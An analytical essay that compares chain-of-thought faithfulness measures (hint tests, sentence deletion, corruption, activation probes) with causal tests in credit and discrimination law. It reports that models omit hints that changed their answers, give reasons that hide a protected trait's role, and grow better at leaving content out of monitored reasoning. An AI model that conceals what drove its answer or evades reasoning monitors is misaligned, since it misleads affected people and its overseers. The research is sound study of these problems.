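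This rule selects cases where the hint passes the but-for test, apart from answers that would have changed by chance. That legal description is inferred from the scoring rule and is not one that Zaman and Srivastava give. When the hint agrees with what the model would have said anyway, the model might ignore the hint, use it along with its own working, or copy it and skip the working. Copying would be preemption, as when CASCADE skips the credit check. In all three cases the answer is the same with or without the hint, so the test excludes them all. A model could copy from a leaked answer key on every question it could solve, and a hint test would not detect it.

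*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) builds a similar standard into training. It rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would have answered without the cue. The reasoning should therefore cite the cue as a reason when the cue changed the answer, and not otherwise. The training added 35 percentage points to a measure of how well the second model detected the cue's influence. But if a model copied a cue that matched its usual answer, an honest "I went with the professor" could lead the second model to predict a different answer without the cue, and the training would penalize that reasoning. To be safe from the penalty, the model would have to add that it would have chosen the same option anyway.

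### Right hints and wrong hints

A July 2026 comparison of thirty models, ten of them Claude models, separated correct hints from incorrect ones. It again used only hints that pointed away from a model's original answer. Anthropic had reported that some recent Claude models hardly used such hints, but every Claude model in the comparison followed some of them. Each disclosed its reliance on a hint more often when the hint was wrong. The other twenty models showed the same pattern, and the median gap was 34 percentage points.

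Overdetermination could explain part of this. A model that follows a wrong hint has little else to cite for its answer. When the hint is correct, sound reasoning also supports the answer. If the model finds that reasoning, either the reasoning or the hint may be enough on its own to produce the answer, and the written explanation can look complete without mentioning the hint.

This could happen even though the comparison used correct hints only on questions that the model had got wrong by itself, because models' answers vary from run to run. Asked again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of these questions right, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Dropping every question that a model got right in any of five attempts reduced the median gap to 19 points. Some redundancy could remain after this check, because a model that gets a question right one time in ten will get it wrong five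 times in a row 59% of the time.

The gap has other possible explanations. A correct hint may prompt the model to look for an argument it would not otherwise have found. The hint then leads to the argument, which leads to the answer, so the hint is a but-for cause rather than one of two sufficient causes. The scoring also mattered. The judge required the reasoning to depend on the hint, and the gap was 21 points when any mention counted. Most of the models also had few usable questions with correct hints. Overdetermination is a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody tested it directly by removing the hint after the model had written its argument.

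The difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it affects results for wrong hints too. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) judged the same 10,276 switched answers from 12 models by three methods. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of the reasoning faithful. Adding a panel of language models to catch what the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason, rated 69.7% faithful. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the search plus panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%.

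Suppose the reasoning mentions the hint (the user's suggestion) and then gives a separate argument for the same option. This presents the answer as overdetermined. The reasoning passes if the test requires only a mention of the hint, but may fail if the text has to show that the answer depended on it. The stricter standard seems better for these cases because the models had switched to the hinted answer. The hint therefore usually made the difference, and describing it as a minor extra is inaccurate.

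### Hints that work through the text

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers had reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then replaced all of this reasoning with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the reasoning passed in many settings, and up to 72% passed in tests of two larger models. In another test of this reasoning, they made the model unlearn one step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way contained a step that mattered.

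They also divided a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

- direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every task, which means the hint changed the answer through the reasoning, even though the text never mentioned the professor.

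These tests respond differently to redundancy. The model might switch its answer when either the hint or the hinted reasoning is present (OR), or only when both are (AND).

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the hint | 1 | 1 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of replacing the hinted reasoning with dots | 0 | 1 |

The direct and indirect effects both start from the case without a hint and add one thing, as denoising a circuit does, so they detect causes that are each enough to produce the answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots leaves the hint in the question, so, like noising, it misses such causes. If the answer stays the same after the replacement, the reasoning may still have been enough to produce it.

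Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint does not prove that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. But reasoning can carry an influence without mentioning it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application after the applicant's religion was changed, its written debt-to-income argument may well have led to the rejection, but it would still have left out the role of religion.

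They also suggest that many omissions happen because a short text cannot include everything. When they sampled more explanations from Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. However, an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor in each explanation would give about the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and a loan applicant gets only one explanation.

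For two other kinds of hint, extra samples helped the small models very little. Zaman and Srivastava take this difference as evidence against random disclosure, but a very low chance of disclosure would also produce a nearly flat curve. They acknowledge that their method cannot rule out another possibility. A model might reach an answer by several routes, only one of which involves the hint, and describe one of the others.

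### Deleting one sentence at a time

Step tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence, inserted mistakes, or replaced the text with filler. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. They cautioned that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. Similarly, a person who decides first and explains later may still give the real reason.

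Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time and then showing each sentence alone. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. They combine the two:

- score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a score of 0.87. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, for a score of about 0. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative.

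If two steps are each enough for the answer, however, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the score is 0. If both steps are needed, the score is 1. The score is therefore highest for a chain of steps that depend on each other and lowest for several good arguments that each support the answer on their own. One of the film reviews contained the words "very, very slow", and any one of GPT-5.4's five sentences about it was enough for a verdict of "negative". That could mean the model ignored all five, or that each repeated the same decisive fact.

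Basu and Chakraborty describe a middle category in which reasoning helps but no particular sentence matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5 on math problems, where accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 2% without, yet necessity was only 1.4%. The 2% may not measure the model's ability without reasoning, which would weaken what looks like strong evidence of redundancy. Without reasoning, the same model also scored only 3% on the film reviews, where guessing between two options should score about 50%. The researchers tried three formats to rule out a problem with how the model presented its answers, and it scored 0% in all of them. Such scores suggest that the model was failing to give a usable answer, not that it was unable to tell a good review from a bad one.

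### A thousand routes, or two?

Basu and Chakraborty try to refute the objection that a model's reasoning would look decorative if it were redundant. Suppose a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone. They infer that necessity is at most 1/k, because deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes. GPT-5.4's necessity is 0.1%, so they conclude that k would have to be at least 1,000, which is an implausible number of ways to judge a film review.

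The inequality gives only an upper limit on the number of routes, k. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% is consistent with any number of routes up to 1,000, including just two.

Another error in the argument is equating breaking a route with changing the answer. In a plain OR of two separate routes, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes. Necessity is therefore exactly 0 with two or more routes. With k routes, it could equal 1/k if the model picked one at random and could not fall back on the others, but then the routes would not be redundant.

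Redundant reasoning can have a necessity above zero if its routes share steps. Suppose ten steps form three routes, which share seven steps and have one extra step each. Deleting any of the seven shared steps changes the answer, so necessity is 70%. Basu and Chakraborty's formula, which rounds 1/necessity up, gives a maximum of two routes, although this example has three.

An average can also mislead. From MiniMax-M2.5's average necessity of 37% on the film reviews, they infer about three routes. But the average would also be 37% if every step was needed for 37% of the reviews and each of the rest had two separate routes to the answer.

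A low necessity score cannot rule out redundancy, but that does not show that GPT-5.4 used its written reasoning. The most obvious second route to the answer is the review itself, which stays in the prompt while the researchers delete sentences about it from the reasoning.

### Testing a step in a damaged context

The True-Thinking Score, from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, can detect some duplicates. It measures how much a step affects the model's confidence in its final answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then after small random changes to the numbers in them. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

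- score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

If an earlier step already gives the answer, a later step that duplicates it has no effect in the first condition but a large effect in the second. The table below is for a case with two steps, A followed by B, where the answer either changes completely or not at all.

| | Either step is enough | Both steps are needed | Steps ignored | Question and steps each enough |
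|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Basu and Chakraborty's score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True-Thinking Score of B | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The True-Thinking Score distinguishes duplicate steps from ignored ones but, like a Shapley value, gives the same number for "either" and "both". The last two columns are identical. When the question alone is enough to produce the answer, deleting or altering steps cannot show whether the model also used them.

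The score can also count a preempted cause as a cause, because altering the earlier steps resembles the reasoning in section 27 of the Restatement. For example, a model's check of its own work might matter only after an earlier mistake, but it would still get credit in a run without mistakes. The score is also biased against early steps, because the researchers read the model's answer immediately after the step they are testing. If the answer requires both step A and a later step B, A scores 0 because it does not produce the answer alone. This bias could by itself explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher.

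On a set of competition math problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were removed together. This is better evidence than removing steps one at a time, because a group of steps that backed each other up would have disappeared at once. However, the model still had the question to work from.

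### Bypass, correction and error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupt one step of a model's written reasoning, delete everything after it and have the model continue. In a bypass, the model continues as if the step had not been corrupted. In self-correction, it identifies and corrects the mistake, and in error propagation, it follows the mistake to a wrong answer. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B on questions it had originally answered correctly.

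| Task | Accuracy | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more on tasks that were harder for the model. The researchers had corrupted the math problems differently from the others, so they also compared tasks that had the same kind of corruption. With altered numbers, error propagation rose from 3.9% on grade-school math to 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. This fits the idea that a model has more than one way to reach the answer to an easy question.

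The line between bypass and self-correction is much less certain. Among continuations without error propagation, the share classified as bypasses went from 4.0% to 89.2% when the judging model's instructions were changed. In a sample of 500, two human annotators agreed on every case of error propagation, and they read many of the supposed self-corrections as bypasses.

Jia and Mu infer that if a model reaches the right answer despite a corrupted step, its written reasoning did not determine that answer. This inference applies the but-for test again. A model that bypasses a corrupted step may have ignored the original step, or may have had the same information from the question. Self-correction shows that the model read the corrupted step. But like self-repair, it is a response to the intervention, so it does not show what role, if any, the original step played.

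Error propagation is also ambiguous. Some corruptions insert a confident wrong answer, which adds a new cause as well as removing an old one. A model might follow the false statement even if it didn't need the true one that was replaced.

### Measuring three properties separately

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes measuring three properties instead of one. It uses P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer.

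- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One of their methods for measuring completeness stops the model from using the prompt when it gives its answer. This can distinguish the cases in the last two columns of the table on steps. Blocking the prompt should change the answer if the model ignored its reasoning, but not if the question and the reasoning were each enough to produce it. In the second case, the reasoning would be sufficient and complete but not necessary, and an auditor who saw all three results could recognize possible redundancy. But Jia and colleagues require all three properties for faithfulness, so their test would fail reasoning that was a genuine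 duplicative cause.

Redundancy may also explain an odd result in Jia and colleagues' validation. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged a hint's influence in 89.4% of switched answers, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less, so this measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure and prefer one based on gradients. They do not discuss duplicates, but reasoning that repeats a hint duplicates information that remains in the prompt when the reasoning is blocked. A model that acknowledges hints more often could therefore appear to depend less on its reasoning.

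*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) uses a framework closer to NESS. For each step, it identifies a minimal set of earlier steps that, with the question, is enough to derive that step. It then compares this logical support with how strongly the model's predictions depend on the earlier text, so it doesn't assume that a model uses a step just because the argument needs it. But its graph of the reasoning records only one minimal set for each step. If a model proves its answer in two ways, the steps of the second proof can count as a detour, whereas NESS would count both proofs as causes.

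### When the answer comes first

Blocking the prompt cannot show whether the model used the reasoning in the original run or would use it only when the prompt is blocked. If the model had already settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, the reasoning was at most a preempted cause.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for signs of this in nine models. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the network's activations, and treated the model as committed to that answer once the estimate passed 30%. The activations and the text matched on whether the model had reached the answer in only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the estimate barely moved while the model kept writing.

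A 30% probability is weak evidence that the model has committed to an answer, and earlier written steps may have helped to produce it. Replacing the text of steps where the estimate had stopped changing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is better evidence. Together, the two results suggest that much of the later text comes too late to cause the answer, though it may still accurately describe how the model reached it.

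Models now need written reasoning less than they did. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the Institute expected. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

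As models become able to answer harder problems from the question alone, deleting a written step will change their answers less often, whether or not they used that step.

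## What kind of cause do disclosure and discrimination laws ask for?

An explanation can pass one causal test and fail another, so an auditor has to decide which test to apply. When a law entitles someone to the explanation, the auditor can look first to that law. American discrimination law specifies causal tests, but most US and EU rules that entitle people to reasons for a credit denial or an automated decision do not. The wording of those rules still excludes some explanations that would score well on common measures of faithfulness.

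### Reasons for a credit denial

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the lender's "principal reasons". Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB doubts that giving more than four reasons would help the applicant.

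This wording handles preemption better than most faithfulness scores. In the CASCADE lending model, a fraud flag causes a denial and prevents the credit check. The lender never considered or scored a flagged applicant's credit, so it cannot give credit as a reason. Two other comments support this reading. A lender that denies credit because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that factor. If a lender combines a scoring system with human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. The second comment concerns human reviewers, so applying it to two automated checks is an analogy. In the PARALLEL model, where both checks run, the lender considered both facts and either was enough for a denial, so the notice should give both.

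The interpretation is less helpful when a scoring system adds up many factors. It allows any method that gives results similar to either of two examples. In both, the lender gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. One example uses the average among applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

Both example methods measure how much a factor worsened the applicant's score, not whether the denial depended on it. The lender that denies anyone with 10 or more risk points would deny the applicant with 9 for missed payments, 9 for debt and 1 for a change of address. Suppose applicants who just pass average 4, 4 and 1 on these items. The applicant is 5 points worse on payments and on debt but no worse on address, so the notice would omit the change of address. The NESS test would include it, since that test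 counts all three items equally. Neither method applies the but-for test, since neither checks whether fixing a factor would have led to approval.

### Guidance withdrawn, duty intact

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In 2023, it issued another on the use of its sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance, and that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". Such guidance generally does not bind lenders, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation remained in place.

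A final rule of April 22, 2026 changed Regulation B itself. Among other changes, it ended liability under the regulation for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks an adequate business justification. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation that the rule left unchanged. The rule had an effective date of July 21, 2026, and at least two lawsuits are challenging it. The later one, filed on October 29, challenges three of the rule's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). None of the three concerns the notices.

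The rule arguably makes faithful notices more important. Under its new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor a protected group. A rejected applicant who relies on Regulation B therefore needs evidence of what the lender acted on, and the notice may be the only explanation they receive.

### A notice that omits the most useful reasons

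*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper by Wells Fargo researchers, proposes a way to choose the reasons listed in an adverse action notice. The bank later applied for a patent on the method. The method converts the model's estimated probability of default, p, to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are higher for riskier applicants. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among groups of related features. The notice names the feature groups with the largest shares.

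Shanklin and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley values split the joint penalty, giving 2 each to history and utilization, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilization alone would remove the whole 4-point penalty. If the utilization figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

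Suppose the lender denies anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference applicant's. This applicant's are 9.5 above. Correcting either history or utilization alone brings the difference down to 5.5, which is low enough for approval. Correcting only delinquency leaves it at 6.5, and correcting only inquiries leaves it at 7. History and utilization, the two factors missing from the notice, are therefore the only but-for causes of the denial.

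The omission also depends on which output the lender chooses to explain. If it computes Shapley values for the decision instead of the log-odds, history and utilization each get 5/12, while delinquency and inquiries each get 1/12. The lender would then list history and utilization, the two factors it left out when it explained the log-odds.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail, as a reverse case from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose the penalty applies if either history or utilization is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place because of the other. The table uses a penalty of 4 in both cases.

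| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Effect of correcting it alone, if the penalty needs both | Effect of correcting it alone, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ranking factors by single corrections puts history and utilization first in one case and last in the other, although together they add 4 in both. With the same cutoff of 6, no single correction would lead to approval in the reverse case, but correcting both would. The applicant needs to know that both have to change, which a list of separate reasons cannot show. Naming all four factors would leave none out, but many models use far more than four.

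Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation does not settle how to treat such interactions. The notices are meant partly to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications, which is a reason not to use a ranking that hides the most useful correction. But a lender could argue that "principal" means responsible for the largest share of the difference. Both readings are defensible until a regulator or court defines the word.

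They find firmer support for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval cutoff, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. The illustration from Wells Fargo instead used a profile at the favorable 75th percentile on every predictor. Suppose a denied applicant uses 30% of their available credit, the same as a typical applicant who just passes, while the favorable profile uses 10%. Comparing the applicant with that profile makes credit use look like a reason for the denial, even though the applicant did as well on it as people the lender approved.

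The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a related statute, does have a causal test. It requires a separate notice when a company takes adverse action based "in whole or in part" on a credit report. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), a case about insurance rates, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "based on" to mean but-for causation. The Court compared the customer's rate with the rate the company would have offered without considering the credit score. Suppose PARALLEL's fraud flag comes from the lender's own records. The lender would have denied an applicant with a flag and a low score even without the credit report, so under the *Safeco* reading the denial was not based on the report. Regulation B would still require the lender to disclose the failed credit check.

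### But-for causes and motivating factors

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), six Supreme Court justices agreed on a two-stage test (Bavli, 2021, *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*). The employee first had to show that the trait was a motivating or substantial factor in the decision. The employer could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

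Congress changed this in 1991. An employee who shows that a protected trait was a motivating factor now establishes a violation, even if other factors motivated the decision. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision without considering the trait, that only limits the remedies. The court can still declare the practice unlawful, issue some injunctions and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire or reinstate the person.

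Elsewhere, the Supreme Court has required the but-for test. In *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned television company sued Comcast, alleging that it had refused to carry the company's channels because of race. Comcast cited a lack of demand and limited bandwidth. The suit was brought under section 1981, an 1866 statute that bars racial discrimination in making contracts, and the Court required the television company to show that race was a but-for cause of the refusal. Loans are contracts, so the ruling also matters to borrowers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. That phrase does not specify a causal test, but a court that followed *Safeco* might well apply the but-for test.

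In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. It applied the but-for test and did not rely on the motivating-factor rule. Because an event can have many but-for causes, the Court reasoned, an employer cannot escape liability just by pointing to another factor that contributed to the decision. This reasoning helps an employee when the decision needed both factors, but not when either alone was enough, because then neither is a but-for cause.

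The result in *Bostock* also depended on what the Court held fixed. The majority compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men, and concluded that changing the employee's sex changed the outcome. Justice Alito objected in dissent that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex. An employer hostile to both gay men and lesbians would fire either one, so changing sex while holding orientation fixed would not change the outcome. An auditor who changes an applicant's sex to see whether a model's output changes must also choose which related features to hold fixed.

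### Bavli's proposal

Bavli argues that the but-for and motivating-factor tests are both inadequate when an employer has a discriminatory motive and a lawful one. In the main example, an employer promotes a man instead of Lisa. The employer believes that men are more capable and is looking for a man, but Lisa is also far less qualified. She would have lost the promotion even without the prejudice, so the prejudice is not a but-for cause. Bavli thinks this result contradicts common intuition and weakens deterrence, since an employer can usually find a legitimate reason afterward. The motivating-factor test would help Lisa, but Bavli objects that it is vague and doesn't require the prejudice to have made any difference.

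Bavli would therefore use NESS and treat such cases like the merged fires in tort law. Lisa's employer would be liable if the prejudice was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient to deny her the promotion. Bavli would rely on the rules about damages to avoid overpaying people for opportunities they would have lost anyway. This would bring discrimination law closer to section 27 of the third Restatement, which also separates causation from the amount a defendant should pay.

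But the example doesn't say how the employer reached the decision. If the employer rejected every woman before comparing qualifications, Lisa's weaker record was a preempted cause and played no part. If the employer compared qualifications first and rejected Lisa on that basis, the prejudice was preempted. The two motives resemble merged fires only if both played a part in the decision.

For example, suppose a hiring model rejects anyone who belongs to a minority religion or lacks a required license, and an applicant meets both descriptions. The table shows whether religion counts as a cause of the rejection under each test, when the model runs both checks and when it stops at the first one the applicant fails. Its answers follow from the definitions of the tests, not from decided cases about software.

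| Test | Both checks run | Religion checked first | License checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No | No |
| Motivating factor | Yes | Yes | No |
| NESS on inputs alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NESS with a completed process | Yes | Yes | No |

Each standard requires something different from an explanation. A but-for claim depends only on whether the model would have accepted the same applicant with a different religion, and in all three designs it would not have. An explanation that mentioned only the missing license would therefore omit nothing that could win such a claim, even if the model had rejected the applicant for religion without checking the license.

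Title VII requires the explanation to show more: whether religion played a part, which determines liability, and whether the rejection would have happened anyway, which determines the remedies. Under Bavli's proposal, the explanation would have to identify a set of conditions sufficient for the rejection and show that religion was necessary to the set. An employer that checked only inputs and outputs would blame religion in the third design too, even though the model never used it.

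The motivating-factor test agrees with the step-by-step version of NESS in this table, so Bavli's change would matter mainly in other cases. Suppose a model rejects anyone with 10 or more points, and an applicant gets 10 for a missing license and 3 for religion. No sufficient set needs the 3 points, so religion fails NESS. But the model counted religion against the applicant, and a court might call that a motivating factor. It seems better for a law intended to deter discrimination to catch this case, since the same 3 points could decide the next application. Bavli's worry about vagueness is also less serious for software than for an employer's private thoughts, because an auditor with access can check whether the model used a trait.

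### European rights to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that she was creditworthy, and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

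The Court interpreted the law as giving people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this requirement by giving them a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

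The phrase "actually applied" resembles the American "actually considered or scored", and would similarly exclude a preempted reason. But the Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a but-for explanation, and it can be incomplete when an outcome is overdetermined. If an applicant has a fraud flag and a low credit score, both facts would have to change to alter the result in either PARALLEL or CASCADE. An accurate but-for explanation would therefore be the same in both cases, even though the procedures actually applied were different. The Court did not discuss such cases or choose between the two kinds of explanation.

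Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions involving certain high-risk systems, including some decisions in which a person makes the final choice. People can ask what role the system played in the decision and what the decision's "main elements" were (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The article does not define "role" or "main elements", so it leaves open whether a main element has to be a but-for cause.

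Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment published that July postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, until December 2, 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), this delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. The right therefore appears to have applied since August 2. A company could argue that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so no system counts as high-risk yet. Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in an annex, which weakens this argument but does not rule it out.

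The annex includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud, as the industry federation Leaseurope points out. The right to an explanation could therefore depend on which check caused the denial. If CASCADE's fraud flag came from a separate fraud-detection system, the credit system never ran for a flagged applicant, so the lender did not decide on the basis of its output. The applicant would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. In PARALLEL, both systems ran, so the applicant would have a stronger claim, unless the lender persuaded a court that "on the basis of" requires a but-for cause. A lender that wanted to avoid explaining the denial would have a reason to misreport which check led to it.

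### Presumed causes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of some data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so a loan denial alone would not qualify.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But courts must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. They must also presume it if the claimant shows that the link is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive's introduction gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut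 either presumption.

These are rules of proof, like the burden that *Summers v. Tice* placed on the two hunters, and they don't define a cause. Suppose defective software makes a pump deliver a lethal dose of insulin, while a nurse independently gives the patient another lethal dose. The court presumes that the defect caused the death, and the manufacturer replies that the patient would have died anyway. Whether this rebuts the presumption depends on whether national law requires the but-for test. The directive prevents manufacturers from paying less on the ground that a third party also caused the damage, but that protection applies only if the defect counts as a cause.

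## What should an explanation audit certify?

Disclosure laws rarely name a causal test, so an auditor usually has to decide what to certify, and that decision can determine whether an explanation passes. For example, the CASCADE lender skips the credit check when an application has a fraud flag. If it told a flagged applicant that a low credit score was the reason for the denial, the explanation would pass an audit of sufficiency but fail an audit of what the model acted on.

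### Five possible certificates

Each causal notion corresponds to a question that someone might reasonably ask an auditor. The table gives the answers for the applicant with both a flag and a low score, in CASCADE and in PARALLEL, which always runs the credit check.

| What the audit certifies | What the answer is good for | PARALLEL | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | Finding a single change that would have led to another result | Neither | Neither |
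| Sufficient sets | Reproducing the result | Flag alone, or score alone | Flag alone, or score alone |
| NESS causes, from inputs alone | Listing every ground that was enough | Flag and score | Flag and score |
| Actual causes, with a completed process | Learning what the model acted on | Flag and score | Flag |
| Degrees of responsibility | Ranking the causes | 1/2 each | Flag 1, score 0 |

An applicant who wants a loan next time needs to know the but-for causes. If there are none, the applicant needs to know the smallest group of changes that would have worked, which here means clearing the flag and raising the score. A regulator who suspects that a lawful reason is hiding an unlawful one could start with the NESS causes, because they include every ground that might have produced the decision. The regulator would then have to find out which of them did. Degrees of responsibility help in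 choosing reasons when a notice has room for only a few, but they need not add up to 1, so nobody should treat them as shares of the decision.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that classify text and explain each label. It calls their explanations "useful traces, not certificates", and recommends checking separately whether an explanation is grounded in the input, whether it supports the label and whether it caused the decision. The CASCADE lender's explanation would pass the checks for grounding and support, since the low score is in the application and favors a denial, but it would fail the check for causation.

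### One standard or several?

If every audit certified the same notion of causation, companies could not pick the test most favorable to them, as the CASCADE lender could by choosing sufficiency. A common standard would also let people compare audits and know what "faithful" meant on a certificate. The natural choice would be actual causation with a completed process, because faithfulness concerns how the model reached its output.

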